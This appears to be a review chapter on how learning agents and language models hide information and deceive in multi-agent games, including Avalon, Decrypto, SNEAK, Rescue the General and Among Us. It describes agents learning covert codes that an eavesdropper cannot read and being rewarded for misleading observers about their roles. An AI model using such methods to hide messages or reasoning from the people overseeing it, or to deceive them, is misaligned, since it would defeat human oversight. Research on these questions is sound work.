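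Oguntola and colleagues call their results preliminary. The results come from one small environment, and the reported rewards are from the best hyperparameters (training settings chosen by the researchers). Reporting the best rewards tends to make a method look better if it has an extra setting to tune, such as λ.

### A separate belief for each observer

In *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) use the task reward to determine whether an agent should reveal or hide its role. The agent estimates what each observer believes about it and updates the estimate by Bayes' rule after every action. A critic learns to predict the task reward for each combination of beliefs. Training then computes how a small change in the agent's policy would alter those beliefs k steps later, and adjusts the policy to move them toward combinations with high predicted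 reward. The best combination may leave a teammate certain and an adversary in doubt, and nobody has to choose a β for either.

The main test was Avalon, a five-player game in which two spies try to sabotage missions without the other three identifying them. The simpler version of the method assumes that every observer sees what the agent sees, so it tracks a single shared belief. The fuller version learns to estimate each observer's view.

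| Method | Win rate (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.343 ± 0.032 |
| Fixed bonus for hiding one's role | 0.243 ± 0.098 |
| Shared belief, k = 1 | 0.363 ± 0.110 |
| Shared belief, k = 3 | 0.423 ± 0.088 |
| Separate beliefs, k = 1 | 0.557 ± 0.048 |
| Separate beliefs, k = 3 | 0.507 ± 0.012 |

Separate beliefs with k = 1 beat the task reward alone by 0.21, or about 3.7 standard errors. The evidence for separating friends from foes is weaker, since separate beliefs beat a shared one by 0.19 at k = 1 and by 0.08 at k = 3, or about 1.6 and 0.9 standard errors. The fixed bonus, which researchers had introduced in another hidden-role game, Rescue the General, did worse than no bonus. Sane and colleagues take this as evidence that always hiding is a poor rule, but the gap is only about one standard error.

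Looking further ahead also has a drawback, because errors in the estimated beliefs build up. Sane and colleagues prove that the total error can grow in proportion to k. In Rescue the General, the win rate fell from 0.205 at k = 3 to 0.066 at k = 5.

Estimating a teammate's and an adversary's beliefs separately doesn't help when both see the same things and start with the same beliefs, because the agent must inform both or neither. The Avalon agents played only against opponents that had trained alongside them, so their win rates don't show whether they could mislead unfamiliar opponents.

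## Passing messages to a partner while an eavesdropper listens

Lowe and colleagues built a small task called covert communication. Alice receives one of two messages and sends a signal that reaches both Bob, her partner, and Eve, an eavesdropper. Alice and Bob share a random key that Eve never receives. Bob and Eve each try to reconstruct the message. Alice and Bob earn reward when Bob succeeds and lose reward when Eve does.

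With two possible messages, one random bit of key is enough, because Alice can use it as Ann used her coin in the earlier message game. Longer messages need one random bit of key for each bit of message, and cryptographers call this scheme a one-time pad. If the message is 1011 and the key is 0110, Alice flips the second and third bits and sends 1101. Bob flips them back. Eve can't narrow down the message at all, because every possible message has an equally likely key that would have produced 1101.

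The agents had to discover such a code from rewards alone. The table shows how often Bob and Eve reconstructed the message when each side trained with MADDPG, which uses centralized critics, or with DDPG, which doesn't.

| Alice and Bob | Eve | Bob correct (%) | Eve correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 96.5 | 52.1 |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 96.8 | 44.4 |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| DDPG | DDPG | 92.7 | 67.6 |

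With MADDPG on both sides, Bob recovered nearly every message and Eve did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. When a DDPG team faced a MADDPG Eve, Bob was right only one percentage point more often than Eve, so he and Alice had barely learned to use the key. Against a DDPG Eve, the DDPG team communicated well but not secretly. Lowe and colleagues observed that rewards in this task can swing as the two sides adapt to each other, and that DDPG often failed to overcome these swings.

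Eve's 44.4% is a worse result for the team than her 52.1%, because with only two messages she could reverse all her answers and be right 55.6% of the time. Any accuracy above or below 50% is a leak. Averaging across runs can hide such leaks. Lowe and colleagues trained with ten random seeds, and if Eve scored 40% in one run and 60% in another, those two runs would average 50%.

### Neural networks that learn to encrypt

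Abadi and Andersen (2016), in *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, had already given three neural networks a harder version of this problem. In their main experiment, Alice's message was 16 random bits long and so was the key, with a new key for every message. Nobody told the networks how to encrypt. Eve learned to minimise the number of bits she got wrong, E(Eve). Alice and Bob learned together to minimise

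E(Bob) + (8 − E(Eve))² / 8²

where E(Bob) is the number of bits Bob got wrong. The second term is zero when Eve gets half the bits wrong, as she would by guessing. It rises to 1 if she gets them all right or all wrong, because an Eve who is always wrong could flip her answers and read everything. The squaring makes small leaks cheap, though. If Eve gets only six bits wrong instead of eight, the penalty is 0.0625. Abadi and Andersen accepted this because the squared term made training more reliable, at the cost of letting Eve do slightly better than chance.

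Training alternated between the two sides, with Eve getting twice as many updates. In one successful run, Alice and Bob first learned to communicate, and Eve gradually learned to read their messages too. After about 10,000 steps they began to prevent her from reading them, and by 15,000 they had mostly succeeded. Changing one bit of the key typically caused large changes in three to six of the 16 numbers Alice sent, so their code was not a one-time pad.

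Abadi and Andersen then froze Alice and Bob and trained five new Eves from scratch for each team. Six of the 20 teams had already failed in training. Against the other 14, the original Eves had gotten more than 7.3 of 16 bits wrong, close to the ideal of eight. The best new Eves got an average of 6.1 bits wrong, and only 4.67 against the leakiest team. Ten teams met Abadi and Andersen's standard for success, which required Bob to make almost no errors and Eve to get at least six bits wrong. Testing a team only against its original Eve therefore understated how much information it leaked.

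Lowe and colleagues emphasise that MADDPG needed none of the earlier work's special measures, such as alternating the training or tailoring the network to the problem. But their Alice had two possible messages, while 16 bits allow 65,536. They also don't report testing against a newly trained Eve, so the 52.1% may understate the leak in the same way.

A shared key seems to have been essential. Abadi and Andersen also tried public-key encryption, in which Bob alone holds a secret and everyone, including Eve, receives a public key derived from it. In most runs, a new Eve could read the messages nearly as well as Bob. One pair of Alice and Bob kept their messages secret from five new Eves, but lost that secrecy when they trained further.

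In another experiment, Alice received three correlated numbers, A, B and C, and published an estimate of a fourth, D, that was supposed to reveal nothing about C. She also sent an encrypted signal that Bob could use to improve on the public estimate. By the end of training, Eve could estimate C no better than a network that received nothing from Alice. Hiding C made the public estimate only slightly less accurate than Bob's.

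### Decrypto: one secret for eight turns

A key is safest when the team uses it only once. If Alice reuses a key, Eve can compare messages for patterns, and if she later learns what an old message meant, she can use that to work out the key. Decrypto, a board game published by Scorpion Masqué, makes a team reuse its key. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts the game for three players to test language models, the programs behind chatbots.

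Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4, which stay the same for the whole game. Each turn goes as follows:

1. Alice draws a secret code of three different digits, such as 3-1-4. There are 24 possible codes, and none comes up twice in a game.
2. She gives one public hint for each digit, in order. A hint must refer to the meaning of the keyword with that number, not to its spelling or sound.
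3. Bob and Eve each guess the code. Bob knows the keywords, and Eve doesn't.
4. Everyone learns the code and both guesses.

A turn counts as a miscommunication if Bob is wrong and as an interception if Eve is right. Eve wins after two miscommunications or two interceptions, and the team wins if it gets through eight turns.

In an example game from the paper, the keywords were "condition", "task", "issue" and "device". The first code was 3-1-4, and Alice's hints were "problem", "pristine" and "iphone". Bob guessed correctly and Eve guessed 2-1-3. Eve then knew that "problem" went with digit 3, "pristine" with digit 1 and "iphone" with digit 4.

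The next code was 3-4-1, and Alice's hints were "github", "xbox" and "shampoo". GitHub is a website where programmers report faults as "issues", an Xbox is a device, and shampoo goes with conditioner. Bob guessed all three digits correctly. Eve guessed 2-4-1. She had some reason to choose the last two digits, because an Xbox and an iPhone are both gadgets, and shampoo leaves hair clean, which is close to "pristine". She missed the first because "github" has no obvious link to "problem" for someone who doesn't know that the keyword is "issue". Alice's best hint was therefore "github", because it was related to the keyword in a different way from the previous hint.

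One of the paper's sample prompts uses the same keywords and the same two codes, but the hints are "problem", "status" and "machine", followed by "conflict", "tool" and "state". Each word in the second set is close in meaning to the earlier hint for the same digit, so Eve could match them without knowing any keywords.

### How Alice should choose a hint

Lupu and colleagues analyse a single turn with the Rational Speech Act framework, a Bayesian model of how speakers choose words and how listeners interpret them. The model begins with a literal listener, who knows the keywords and considers every code that fits the hints equally likely. Suppose the keywords are "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane", and the hints are "fusion", "Zeus" and "pilot". "Fusion" fits both "star" (nuclear fusion) and "jazz" (jazz fusion), so the code could be 1-3-4 or 2-3-4. If no other code fits, the literal listener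 gives each a probability of 1/2.

Alice rates a set of hints u for a code m by

U(u, m) = β log P(literal listener picks m | u) + ε log [1 − P(Eve picks m | u)]

The weights β and ε, both between 0 and 1, reflect how much a miscommunication or an interception would hurt on this turn. The hint-giver then chooses hints with probability proportional to exp(λU), where a higher λ means she picks the best hints more reliably.

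When both weights are 1, exp(U) is the literal listener's chance of being right times Eve's chance of being wrong. Suppose Alice has an obvious set of hints that the listener would decode with probability 0.95 and Eve with probability 0.6, and a subtler set that they would decode with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, respectively. The obvious set scores 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 and the subtle one 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With λ = 1, Alice picks the subtle set 63% of the time, and with λ = 3, 83% of the time. On the last turn, if Eve has no interceptions yet, a single interception can no longer lose the game, so ε is 0 and Alice should use the obvious hints.

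Bob can do better than the literal listener if he weights each code by the probability that Alice would have given these hints for it. Suppose an earlier hint for "jazz" was "saxophone", so that Eve would pick 2-3-4 with probability 0.5 and 1-3-4 with probability only 0.1. If Alice had meant jazz, another musical hint would have been risky. If all the weights are 1 and Alice had equally good alternatives for either code, Bob should give 1-3-4 a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%. To calculate this, he has to consider what Alice believes about Eve's beliefs.

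Alice's model of Eve need not be exact for her to do best, although Lupu and colleagues conclude that it must be. If she sometimes picks the riskier of two hints, she would do so less often with a model that exaggerated the difference in risk, though she does need to know which hint is riskier.

### How many mistakes a team can afford

If a mistake has the same probability p on every turn, independently of the other turns, the chance of at most one in eight turns is

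(1 − p)⁸ + 8p(1 − p)⁷

At p = 5%, a team has about a 94% chance of staying within a given limit. A team that miscommunicates on 5% of turns and has its messages intercepted by Eve on another 5% must stay within both limits, so it survives about 0.94 × 0.94, or 89%, of games. Raising either rate alone to 25% reduces survival to about 35%.

Under the formula, a team also survives more often when its miscommunication and interception rates are balanced. Rates of 5% and 25% have the same total as 15% and 15%, but the balanced team survives 43% of games. A team that rarely miscommunicates but is often intercepted would therefore gain from subtler hints, even if each interception it avoided led to one more miscommunication.

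In real play, Eve's chance of intercepting a message rises as hints accumulate. On the first turn she has no past hints to compare and can only guess, with a 1 in 24 chance of being right. If her success rate rose in equal steps from 4% on the first turn to 46% on the eighth, it would still average 25%, and a team with a 5% miscommunication rate would survive about 33% of games instead of 35%. Most of the interceptions would come late, however, so Alice has reason to think about later turns when she picks an early hint. The Bayesian account leaves this out because it treats each turn separately.

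### Partners who share an association

Lupu and colleagues wrote simple players based on word embeddings to find out how well a team could do if its members understood each other perfectly. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses have similar lists. For each digit, Alice takes the K nouns most similar to its keyword, discards any that are closer to another keyword, and picks one at random as the hint. Bob matches each hint to the most similar keyword. Eve averages the past hints for each digit and finds the best-fitting assignment of digits to the new hints.

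If Alice and Bob use the same embedding, Bob never makes a mistake. A larger K then makes the team stronger, because the hints get less obvious to Eve while remaining clear to Bob. If their embeddings differ, a larger K hurts the team badly. Lupu and colleagues paired GloVe with Word2Vec, two standard embeddings built from different collections of text. The players coordinated well at low values of K, but most of their games ended in miscommunication when K was above 128. For example, "oil" is the fiftieth most similar noun to "fire" in GloVe but isn't among the first thousand in Word2Vec.

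The weak associations that hide a message from Eve work only if the partner has the same ones. Two teammates who share a coin but haven't agreed what heads means have the same problem. For comparisons with language models, Lupu and colleagues set K to 16, where the two embeddings still worked well together.

### Language models in 2024 and 2025

The language models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, so the scores are best treated as a historical record. In the main tournament, Lupu and colleagues tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, over 32 games with each of three random seeds. Eve won the great majority of games between language models. The embedding players did better than the language models on both sides, but the two kinds of player worked badly as partners.

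The language models were weakest at giving hints. In one game, the smaller Llama had already used "steed", "charger" and "mount" as hints for "horse", and its next hint was "beast". For "house", it followed "dwelling", "abode", "mansion" and "residence" with "shelter". Eve only had to notice that the words were near-synonyms.

The prompt may have encouraged this. Its one worked example for Alice gives "flame" as a hint for "fire" after an earlier hint of "heat", and "cap" for "hat" after "top". But human players saw the same prompts, and when Lupu and colleagues tried 625 combinations of prompts on the two Llama models, the average game length hardly changed.

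Using the same model for Alice and Bob gave no advantage over using two different ones. The same model could make different associations when playing different roles. In one game, a Llama Alice gave "biology" as a hint for "cell", and a Llama Bob took it to mean "mother".

### Human teams

Lupu and colleagues also recorded ten games in which two people played against Llama 3.1-70B, the larger Llama. The people won four. Over 69 turns they had 11 miscommunications and 12 interceptions, or about 16% and 17% of turns. At those rates, the constant-rate formula predicts that a team would survive about 37% of games, close to the 40% they achieved.

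The researchers then replayed these games with the same human hints but replaced either Eve or Bob with a program. The table shows totals for the ten games, averaged over three runs.

| Player | As Eve: interceptions | As Eve: human team's wins | As Bob: miscommunications | As Bob: team's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 8.0 | 40% | 20.0 | 0% |
| GloVe | 9.0 | 20% | 20.0 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 6.3 | 47% | 20.0 | 0% |
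| Llama 3.1-70B | 8.3 | 47% | 18.7 | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 37% | 17.3 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.0 | 20% | 18.7 | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.0 | 20% | 12.7 | 17% |
| Human Bob (original games) | – | – | 11 | 40% |

DeepSeek-R1 intercepted people's messages more often than any other player, but as Bob it misunderstood them as often as Llama 3.1-70B did. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to the human Bobs. The embedding players, which never fail with a partner like themselves, lost all ten games through miscommunication. But these games were replays, so Alice, who had written her hints for a human partner, couldn't adapt when the new Bob misunderstood her. The results might have been better in live games.

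Ten games is also a very small sample, so a win rate of 40% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Llama 3.1-70B made 12 interceptions in the original games but averaged 8.3 when it faced the same hints again. Lupu and colleagues write that people won 33% of games against even the strongest Eves, but their results give 20%.

### Predicting what Eve will guess

Lupu and colleagues also used Decrypto to test theory of mind directly. One test adapts an experiment in which children find pencils in a sweet box and are then asked what they thought was inside before they looked. A model playing Eve first guesses the keywords. The researchers then reveal them and ask the model, in separate prompts, what it thought they were before the reveal and what another interceptor who hadn't seen them would think they were.

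A model passes the easy version of this test if it gives any answer other than the true keywords, and most models did well. To pass the hard version, it has to repeat its own earlier guess. No model did this more than 10% of the time, even with the randomness in its output set to zero. The hard version may be too strict for the question about another interceptor, since two interceptors with the same evidence could reasonably guess different words.

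In the other test, Alice gives her hints and then predicts Eve's guess. Eve intercepted on about 52% of turns, but every model except Llama 3.1-70B predicted that she would intercept on nearly every turn, even the first, when she can only guess. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the secret keywords among the things Eve knew. OpenAI's o1 made a similar mistake even when the prompt stressed that Eve did not know the keywords.

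Llama 3.1-70B correctly inferred that Eve would have to guess at random on the first turn, but it predicted her guesses less accurately than the other models did. This can happen because Eve succeeds about half the time, so a model that always predicts an interception will be right about half the time. A model that correctly predicts she will fail must also predict which wrong code she will pick. Scoring by accuracy therefore favours always predicting an interception, which is the mistake the test is meant to detect.

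If Alice expected Eve to read her hints, she should have chosen different ones. At a constant interception rate of 52%, even a team that never miscommunicated would survive less than 3% of games. Lupu and colleagues suspect that the newer models' training is partly to blame, because it rewarded them for always giving a definite answer to problems with checkable solutions, but they did not test this.

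### Newer models on a simpler test

The published Decrypto scores have changed little since. In the 2026 version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, for the ICML machine-learning conference, language models still do worse than people and embedding-based players on key measures. An October 2026 survey, *Agentic Large Language Models*, cites the 2025 results.

*SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested later models on a related task based on the party game The Chameleon. The model sees up to 12 words from one category, one of which is secret, and writes a single short message. An ally who knows the secret must pick that message out from among five decoys, which tests whether the message shows that its writer knew the secret too. A "chameleon" who doesn't know the secret tries to guess it from the message. If the secret is "hat", "rabbit" is a good message,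 because it suggests a magician's trick to someone who is already thinking of hats.

Avsian and Heck define utility as the probability that the ally is right, rescaled so that 0 means chance and 1 means certainty. Leakage is the same measure for the chameleon. The score for a message is utility × (1 − leakage). If the ally picks the right message out of six with probability 0.9, utility is 0.88. If the chameleon picks the right word out of 12 with probability 0.4, leakage is about 0.35 and the score is about 0.58. The table shows averages as percentages.

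| Source of the message | Utility | Leakage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (best of three) | 91.3 | 33.8 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2 | 59.2 | 34.9 |
| Synonym for the category | 31.5 | 7.6 | 28.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.4 | 69.2 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5 | 49.9 | 21.0 |
| Synonym for the secret word | 75.7 | 71.0 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.3 | 11.9 | 9.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored lower than a rule that simply paraphrases the category. Gemma 3, a much smaller model from Google, scored higher than either model. Its score rose to 40.8 when it wrote one message and then a second message hinting at the first. The extra step reduced its leakage from 59.2 to 26.4, but also reduced its utility from 92.2 to 63.3. The same procedure raised GPT-5.4's score by less than two points.

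These results are weaker evidence that the models cannot keep secrets than they seem. The models were told that the message "should strongly hint at the secret word" and help distinguish it from the other candidates, which is what the chameleon needs. They were asked not to reveal the word directly, but were not told that an adversary would try to infer it. The human score is also inflated, because Avsian and Heck collected three answers to each problem and kept the highest-scoring one. The ally and the chameleon were themselves older language models, so a message could lose points for being too subtle for them.

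## Hidden-role games: working with allies without being identified

In Decrypto, Alice knows that Bob is her partner and Eve is her opponent, but in a hidden-role game, the players' sides are secret. Players have to work out whom to trust from what everyone says and does, and an action that helps an ally can reveal that the two are on the same side.

### Merlin's problem

Avalon is a hidden-role board game. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2019) describes the five-player version, which has three good players and two evil ones. The evil players know each other. One good player, Merlin, also knows who is evil, but the other two, the loyal servants, know only their own roles.

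The game has up to five missions. For each one, a player proposes a team of two or three, and everyone votes on it publicly. The members of an approved team then secretly choose success or failure. Good players must choose success, and a single choice of failure makes the mission fail. If three missions succeed, an evil player called the Assassin guesses which player is Merlin. The evil side wins if the guess is right, and otherwise the good side wins.

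Merlin therefore can't just announce who is evil, and even voting silently is risky. Suppose Merlin votes correctly 80% of the time, meaning against teams with an evil member and for teams without one, while the servants vote correctly half the time. After three votes, one good player has been right three times, another twice and the third once. By Bayes' rule, the Assassin should give them probabilities of about 76%, 19% and 5% of being Merlin. If Merlin always voted correctly, the Assassin would be certain that the first player was Merlin.

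The servants learn less from the same votes, because they don't know who is evil and so can't tell which votes were correct. Here the adversary knows more than the friends, unlike in Kulkarni and colleagues' setting, where the friendly observer knew more than the adversary. Merlin can still help because the servants need to know who is evil, which the Assassin already knows, while the Assassin needs to know who the information is coming from. *InMind* (2025) notes that servants also have to protect Merlin's cover by not voicing their own suspicions too openly.

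The evil players can also expose each other. If both are on a two-person mission, only one of them needs to vote for failure. If both do, everyone learns that both are evil, because the number of fail votes is public. If each leaves it to the other, the mission succeeds. Deciding by separate coin flips would produce exactly one fail vote only half the time, so they need to agree on a rule in advance, such as leaving it to whoever sits nearer the leader.

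### What Merlin is worth

In *Hidden-Role Games*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) calculated how often the good side can win if both sides play as well as possible. They assume that every pair of players can talk in private. If more than half of the players are good, they can use cryptographic methods to imitate a trusted referee, who collects private reports and tells everyone what to do. Merlin can report the evil players without anyone else learning who made the report, but the evil players can also send false reports, including claims to be Merlin.

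The table shows the results for five players. In some versions, one or both evil players are hidden from Merlin. Percival, who is good, knows which two players are Merlin and the evil Morgana, but can't tell them apart.

| Special roles | Good side completes three missions | Assassin then names Merlin | Good side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | – | 30.0% |
| Merlin | 100% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
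| Merlin, one evil player hidden | 66.9% | 38.7% | 41.0% |
| Merlin, both evil players hidden | 50.0% | 44.4% | 27.8% |
| Merlin, one evil player hidden, Percival, Morgana | 90.5% | 38.3% | 55.8% |

The first two rows have simple explanations. Carminati and colleagues show that the result is the same if the two-person missions always succeed, so the good side needs only one success in the three three-person missions. There are ten possible trios, and without any information the good side gets three guesses, which gives 3/10. With Merlin, at most three people can claim the role because only two players are evil, so three missions are enough to try every claimant's list. The Assassin learns nothing about who sent the true report and has to guess among three good players.

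A Merlin who can't see either evil player is worse for the good side than no Merlin, because the evil side gains a second way to win.

People playing Avalon usually talk in public. In the all-human online games that Serrino and colleagues collected, the good side won 40.3% of the time, well below the 66.7% in the table. Some of that gap must come from ordinary mistakes, so it doesn't directly measure the value of private conversation.

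Serrino and colleagues also built a program, DeepRole, that ignores conversation. It assigns a probability to each of the 60 possible arrangements of roles, updates these probabilities after every vote and mission, and uses them to plan its moves. When DeepRole joined four people, its side won 60.0% of 80 games, compared with 48.1% for a person in the same position, a difference of about two standard errors. On the good side alone, the win rates were 51.4% and 40.3%, a difference of only 1.3 standard errors. Still, DeepRole was at least competitive without speaking or listening, so votes and mission results must carry a good deal of information about roles.

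Language models seem to find Merlin's job hard. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, ran 188 games between copies of GPT-5.1 and varied the model's reasoning effort in 18 of them. In those 18, the Assassin named Merlin correctly in 67% of attempts at low effort, 75% at medium and 100% at high. Three or four attempts at each level are too few to establish a trend, but the combined rate is far above the one in three expected from guessing. The players also remembered earlier games, which may have helped the Assassin.

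The evil players sometimes concealed themselves by letting early missions succeed. They did this in nine of the 12 games with medium or high effort, compared with 27 of 76 low-effort games from the rest of the study. This strategy gives up a chance to sabotage one mission in return for a place on a later one.

### Rescue the General

In Avalon, everyone sees the same votes and results. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) introduces Rescue the General, a game designed to let players have very different ideas of what is going on. Soldiers move around a grid 32 tiles wide and see only five or six tiles in each direction. They can move and shoot but can't send messages.

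The main version has three teams:

- Four blue soldiers know which direction the general is in and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them.
- One red soldier doesn't know where the general is and must find and kill him.
- One green soldier harvests trees and has no stake in what happens to the general.

Each soldier has a personal colour, so others can remember what it did earlier. Only red can see the team colours of the soldiers in view. The blue soldiers don't know which of the others are blue, even though they need each other's help.

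| Event | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| General killed | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| General rescued | −10 | 0 | enough to bring blue's total to 10 |
| Time runs out | +5 | 0 | −5 |
| Green harvests a tree | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Blue also earns small rewards for reaching the general and for moving him toward the edge. Without these, the agents might rarely rescue him by chance and so have little to learn from.

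A blue soldier that heads straight for the general helps other blue soldiers recognise it. It can't hide its team from red, but its route may show red where the general is. Red, by contrast, can look harmless only by delaying its search or its attack. Red is alone in this version, so the experiment tests whether an agent can hide its role, but not whether it can do so while helping an ally.

### Bayesian belief manipulation

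Aitchison and colleagues gave red an intrinsic reward for misleading others about its role, which they call Bayesian belief manipulation. For each observer, red estimates how much an action a would change the observer's belief in red's true role:

ρ = π_true(a | h) / Σ_z P(z) π_z(a | h)

Here π_z(a | h) is the probability that a soldier with role z takes action a, P(z) is the observer's current probability for that role, and h is what the observer thinks red has seen. Red has to estimate all of these from its own limited view. Seeing the action multiplies the observer's belief in the true role by ρ, and red's bonus is −log ρ.

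Suppose a blue soldier knows only the team sizes and gives each other soldier a probability of 0.2 of being red, 0.2 of being green and 0.6 of being blue. If red shoots toward the general, which a red soldier would do with probability 0.5 and any other soldier with probability 0.1, then ρ = 0.5/0.18, or about 2.8. The blue soldier's belief that the shooter is red rises from 0.2 to 0.56, and red loses about 1.02. If red instead walks to a tree, which a green soldier would do with probability 0.6 and any other soldier with probability 0.1, then ρ = 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The belief falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and red gains about 0.69.

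The same shot can look innocent given a different history h. If blue doesn't know that red has seen the general, it has no reason to think a red soldier would be especially likely to fire in that direction, so ρ is close to 1 and red incurs no penalty.

The mutual-information penalty of Strouse and colleagues is smallest when an agent's behaviour reveals nothing, but this bonus keeps growing as the observer becomes more wrong, so it rewards deception as well as concealment. Red can earn a positive bonus on average only if the observer is mistaken about red's policy or about what red has seen. If the observer knows both exactly, the average of log ρ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so the average bonus cannot be positive.

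During training, a second network estimates what other agents predict red would do in each role. It learns from those agents' actual predictions, which makes this a form of centralized training. The agents play without this network afterwards. Red gets the bonus for every soldier in view and for a random 10% of the rest.

### What the bonus changed

Aitchison and colleagues trained four groups of agents with the bonus for red and four without it. Blue players gave the true roles an average probability of 0.617 (95% CI ±0.08) against deceptive opponents and 0.707 (±0.07) against non-deceptive ones. The intervals overlap and the difference is about 1.7 standard errors, so the evidence for a difference is suggestive but not firm.

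According to Aitchison and colleagues, a blue player using only the known team sizes would score 0.659, so deception left blue worse off than if it had seen nothing. But 0.659 lies inside both confidence intervals. The figure is also hard to reproduce, because the averages are geometric, and a blue player that is certain of its own role and gives the other five the probabilities above would average only about 0.45. Some training games started with a player missing, which would raise that average, though probably not to 0.659. If the true baseline is nearer 0.45, blue learned something useful about the roles even when red was deceptive.

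The effect on winning was small. Aitchison and colleagues report scores instead of win rates, and red's average rose from −8.71 ± 0.04 without the bonus to −7.21 ± 0.58 with it. Red gets −10 for a rescue and either 5 or 10 otherwise. These averages therefore imply that blue rescued the general in 91–94% of games without the bonus and 81–86% with it. Red's improvement appeared only at the end of training. Blue learned more slowly against deceptive opponents but eventually did equally well.

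Aitchison and colleagues also recorded the bonus each agent would have earned if eligible. Without the incentive, red did not learn to deceive. Deception may be worth little to red in this game, or it may be too hard to discover by trial and error. Blue learned to act honestly, as expected of soldiers that need to find each other. Green also began honestly but became more deceptive over time, although it received no bonus for this. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had learned to pass itself off as green, which made blue hostile to green soldiers and gave green a reason to hide.

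### Language models in Among Us

Red could mislead others only through its movements and shots. In Among Us, players can also talk. Most are crewmates who carry out tasks around a map, while one or more impostors try to kill them without being caught. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the survivors discuss their suspicions and vote on whether to eject a player. The crew wins by finishing its tasks or ejecting every impostor, and the impostors win once there are as many of them as crewmates.

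In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran a text-based hidden-role game 1,100 times, with Meta's Llama 3.2 playing every role. They tested 11 combinations of crewmates and impostors, 100 times each. Each game had four to eight players, and each meeting had three rounds of discussion before the vote. They did not tell the impostors how to deceive.

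Another model, Gemini, sorted deceptive statements into three types:

- falsification, such as inventing an alibi;
- concealment, such as leaving out that a killing took place nearby;
- equivocation, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened."

On a sample of 50 statements, Gemini's labels matched human coders' labels 86% of the time, while two human coders agreed with each other 73% of the time. Over three runs on the full data, Gemini gave 87% of statements the same label every time. The sample provides little evidence about the rarer types, since it would contain only about one falsification at the rate found in the games.

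Equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive statements, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. The other 6.0% were missing or impossible to classify. Games with more ejections had more equivocation (correlation 0.57), but equivocation had no measurable effect on who won. Milkowski and Weninger conclude that the impostors used deception defensively, becoming vague to avoid suspicion, and that this did little to help them win.

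The first half of that conclusion is less secure than the second. Games with more ejections tend to have more meetings, so players say more of everything, including vague things, which might partly explain the correlation. A crewmate who saw nothing may also sound evasive, a general difficulty in labelling deception. And the vagueness may be specific to Llama 3.2, a small model from 2024, or to safety training that discourages outright lies, as Milkowski and Weninger suggest.

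The analysis of deceptive speech also didn't examine whether impostors protected one another. Impostors won more often when there were more of them, but a larger group also needs fewer kills to match the crew's numbers. *Lies We Can See* (2026) moves the game into a three-dimensional world where agents can mislead through their movements as well as their words.

### Does earlier dialogue help expose a lie?

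A vague or false statement might be easier to recognise if the listener remembers what the speaker said before. Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2026), in *Looking Into The Past*, tested this on 2,384 messages from 20 Avalon games played by people. They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash whether each message was true or deceptive, with and without the earlier messages from that game.

| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
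|---|---|---|
| Gemini, message alone | 0.378 | 0.520 |
| Gemini, with earlier dialogue | 0.695 | 0.525 |
| Always answering "true" | 0.820 | 0.500 |

Clay and colleagues present the rise in accuracy as evidence that earlier dialogue helps, but 82% of the messages were true, so a method can achieve high accuracy by rarely labeling a message deceptive. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on true and deceptive messages, hardly changed.

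Adding the dialogue raised the share of true messages that Gemini 2.0 Flash recognised from about 30% to 79%, but lowered the share of deceptive ones it recognised from about 74% to 26%. The model became more likely to judge any message true, but almost no better at telling the two kinds apart. Changing the prompt made little difference either, with accuracies between 0.506 and 0.548 on a sample that was half deceptive. The model is old, and a current one might make better use of the dialogue.

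Even a perfect lie detector would not identify the evil players, because Merlin also has to lie. Clay and colleagues themselves found the messages hard to label.

### Knowing one's allies and having to find them

In Avalon and Among Us, the members of a small side know each other, and the larger side has to find out who they are. The matching game shows how much this knowledge can matter. When Ann and Ben know who the opponent is and share a secret coin, they win half the time. Carminati and colleagues prove that if any of the three players might be the opponent, and only the opponent knows who it is, the other two can guarantee winning only 1/4 of the time, even if every pair can talk in private. With five players, one of them the opponent, four allies who know each other and share a coin still win half the time. If they don't know each other, they win 1/6 of the time with private conversation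 and 1/16 without it.

Allies who know each other can agree on a secret before play begins, but players who learn their sides only afterwards can't, because their future opponents will also know whatever the group agrees on. A very small shared secret can be enough to solve this. In another of Carminati and colleagues' examples, two good players and one evil player elect a winner, and the good side wins if that player is good. The evil player can claim to be good, so the good side wins at most 2/3 of the time. But if one good player's card carries a sun and the other's a moon, and everyone announces a symbol, the evil player can only copy one of them or name something else. Anyone who is the only player to announce a sun or a moon must be good, so the good side always wins.

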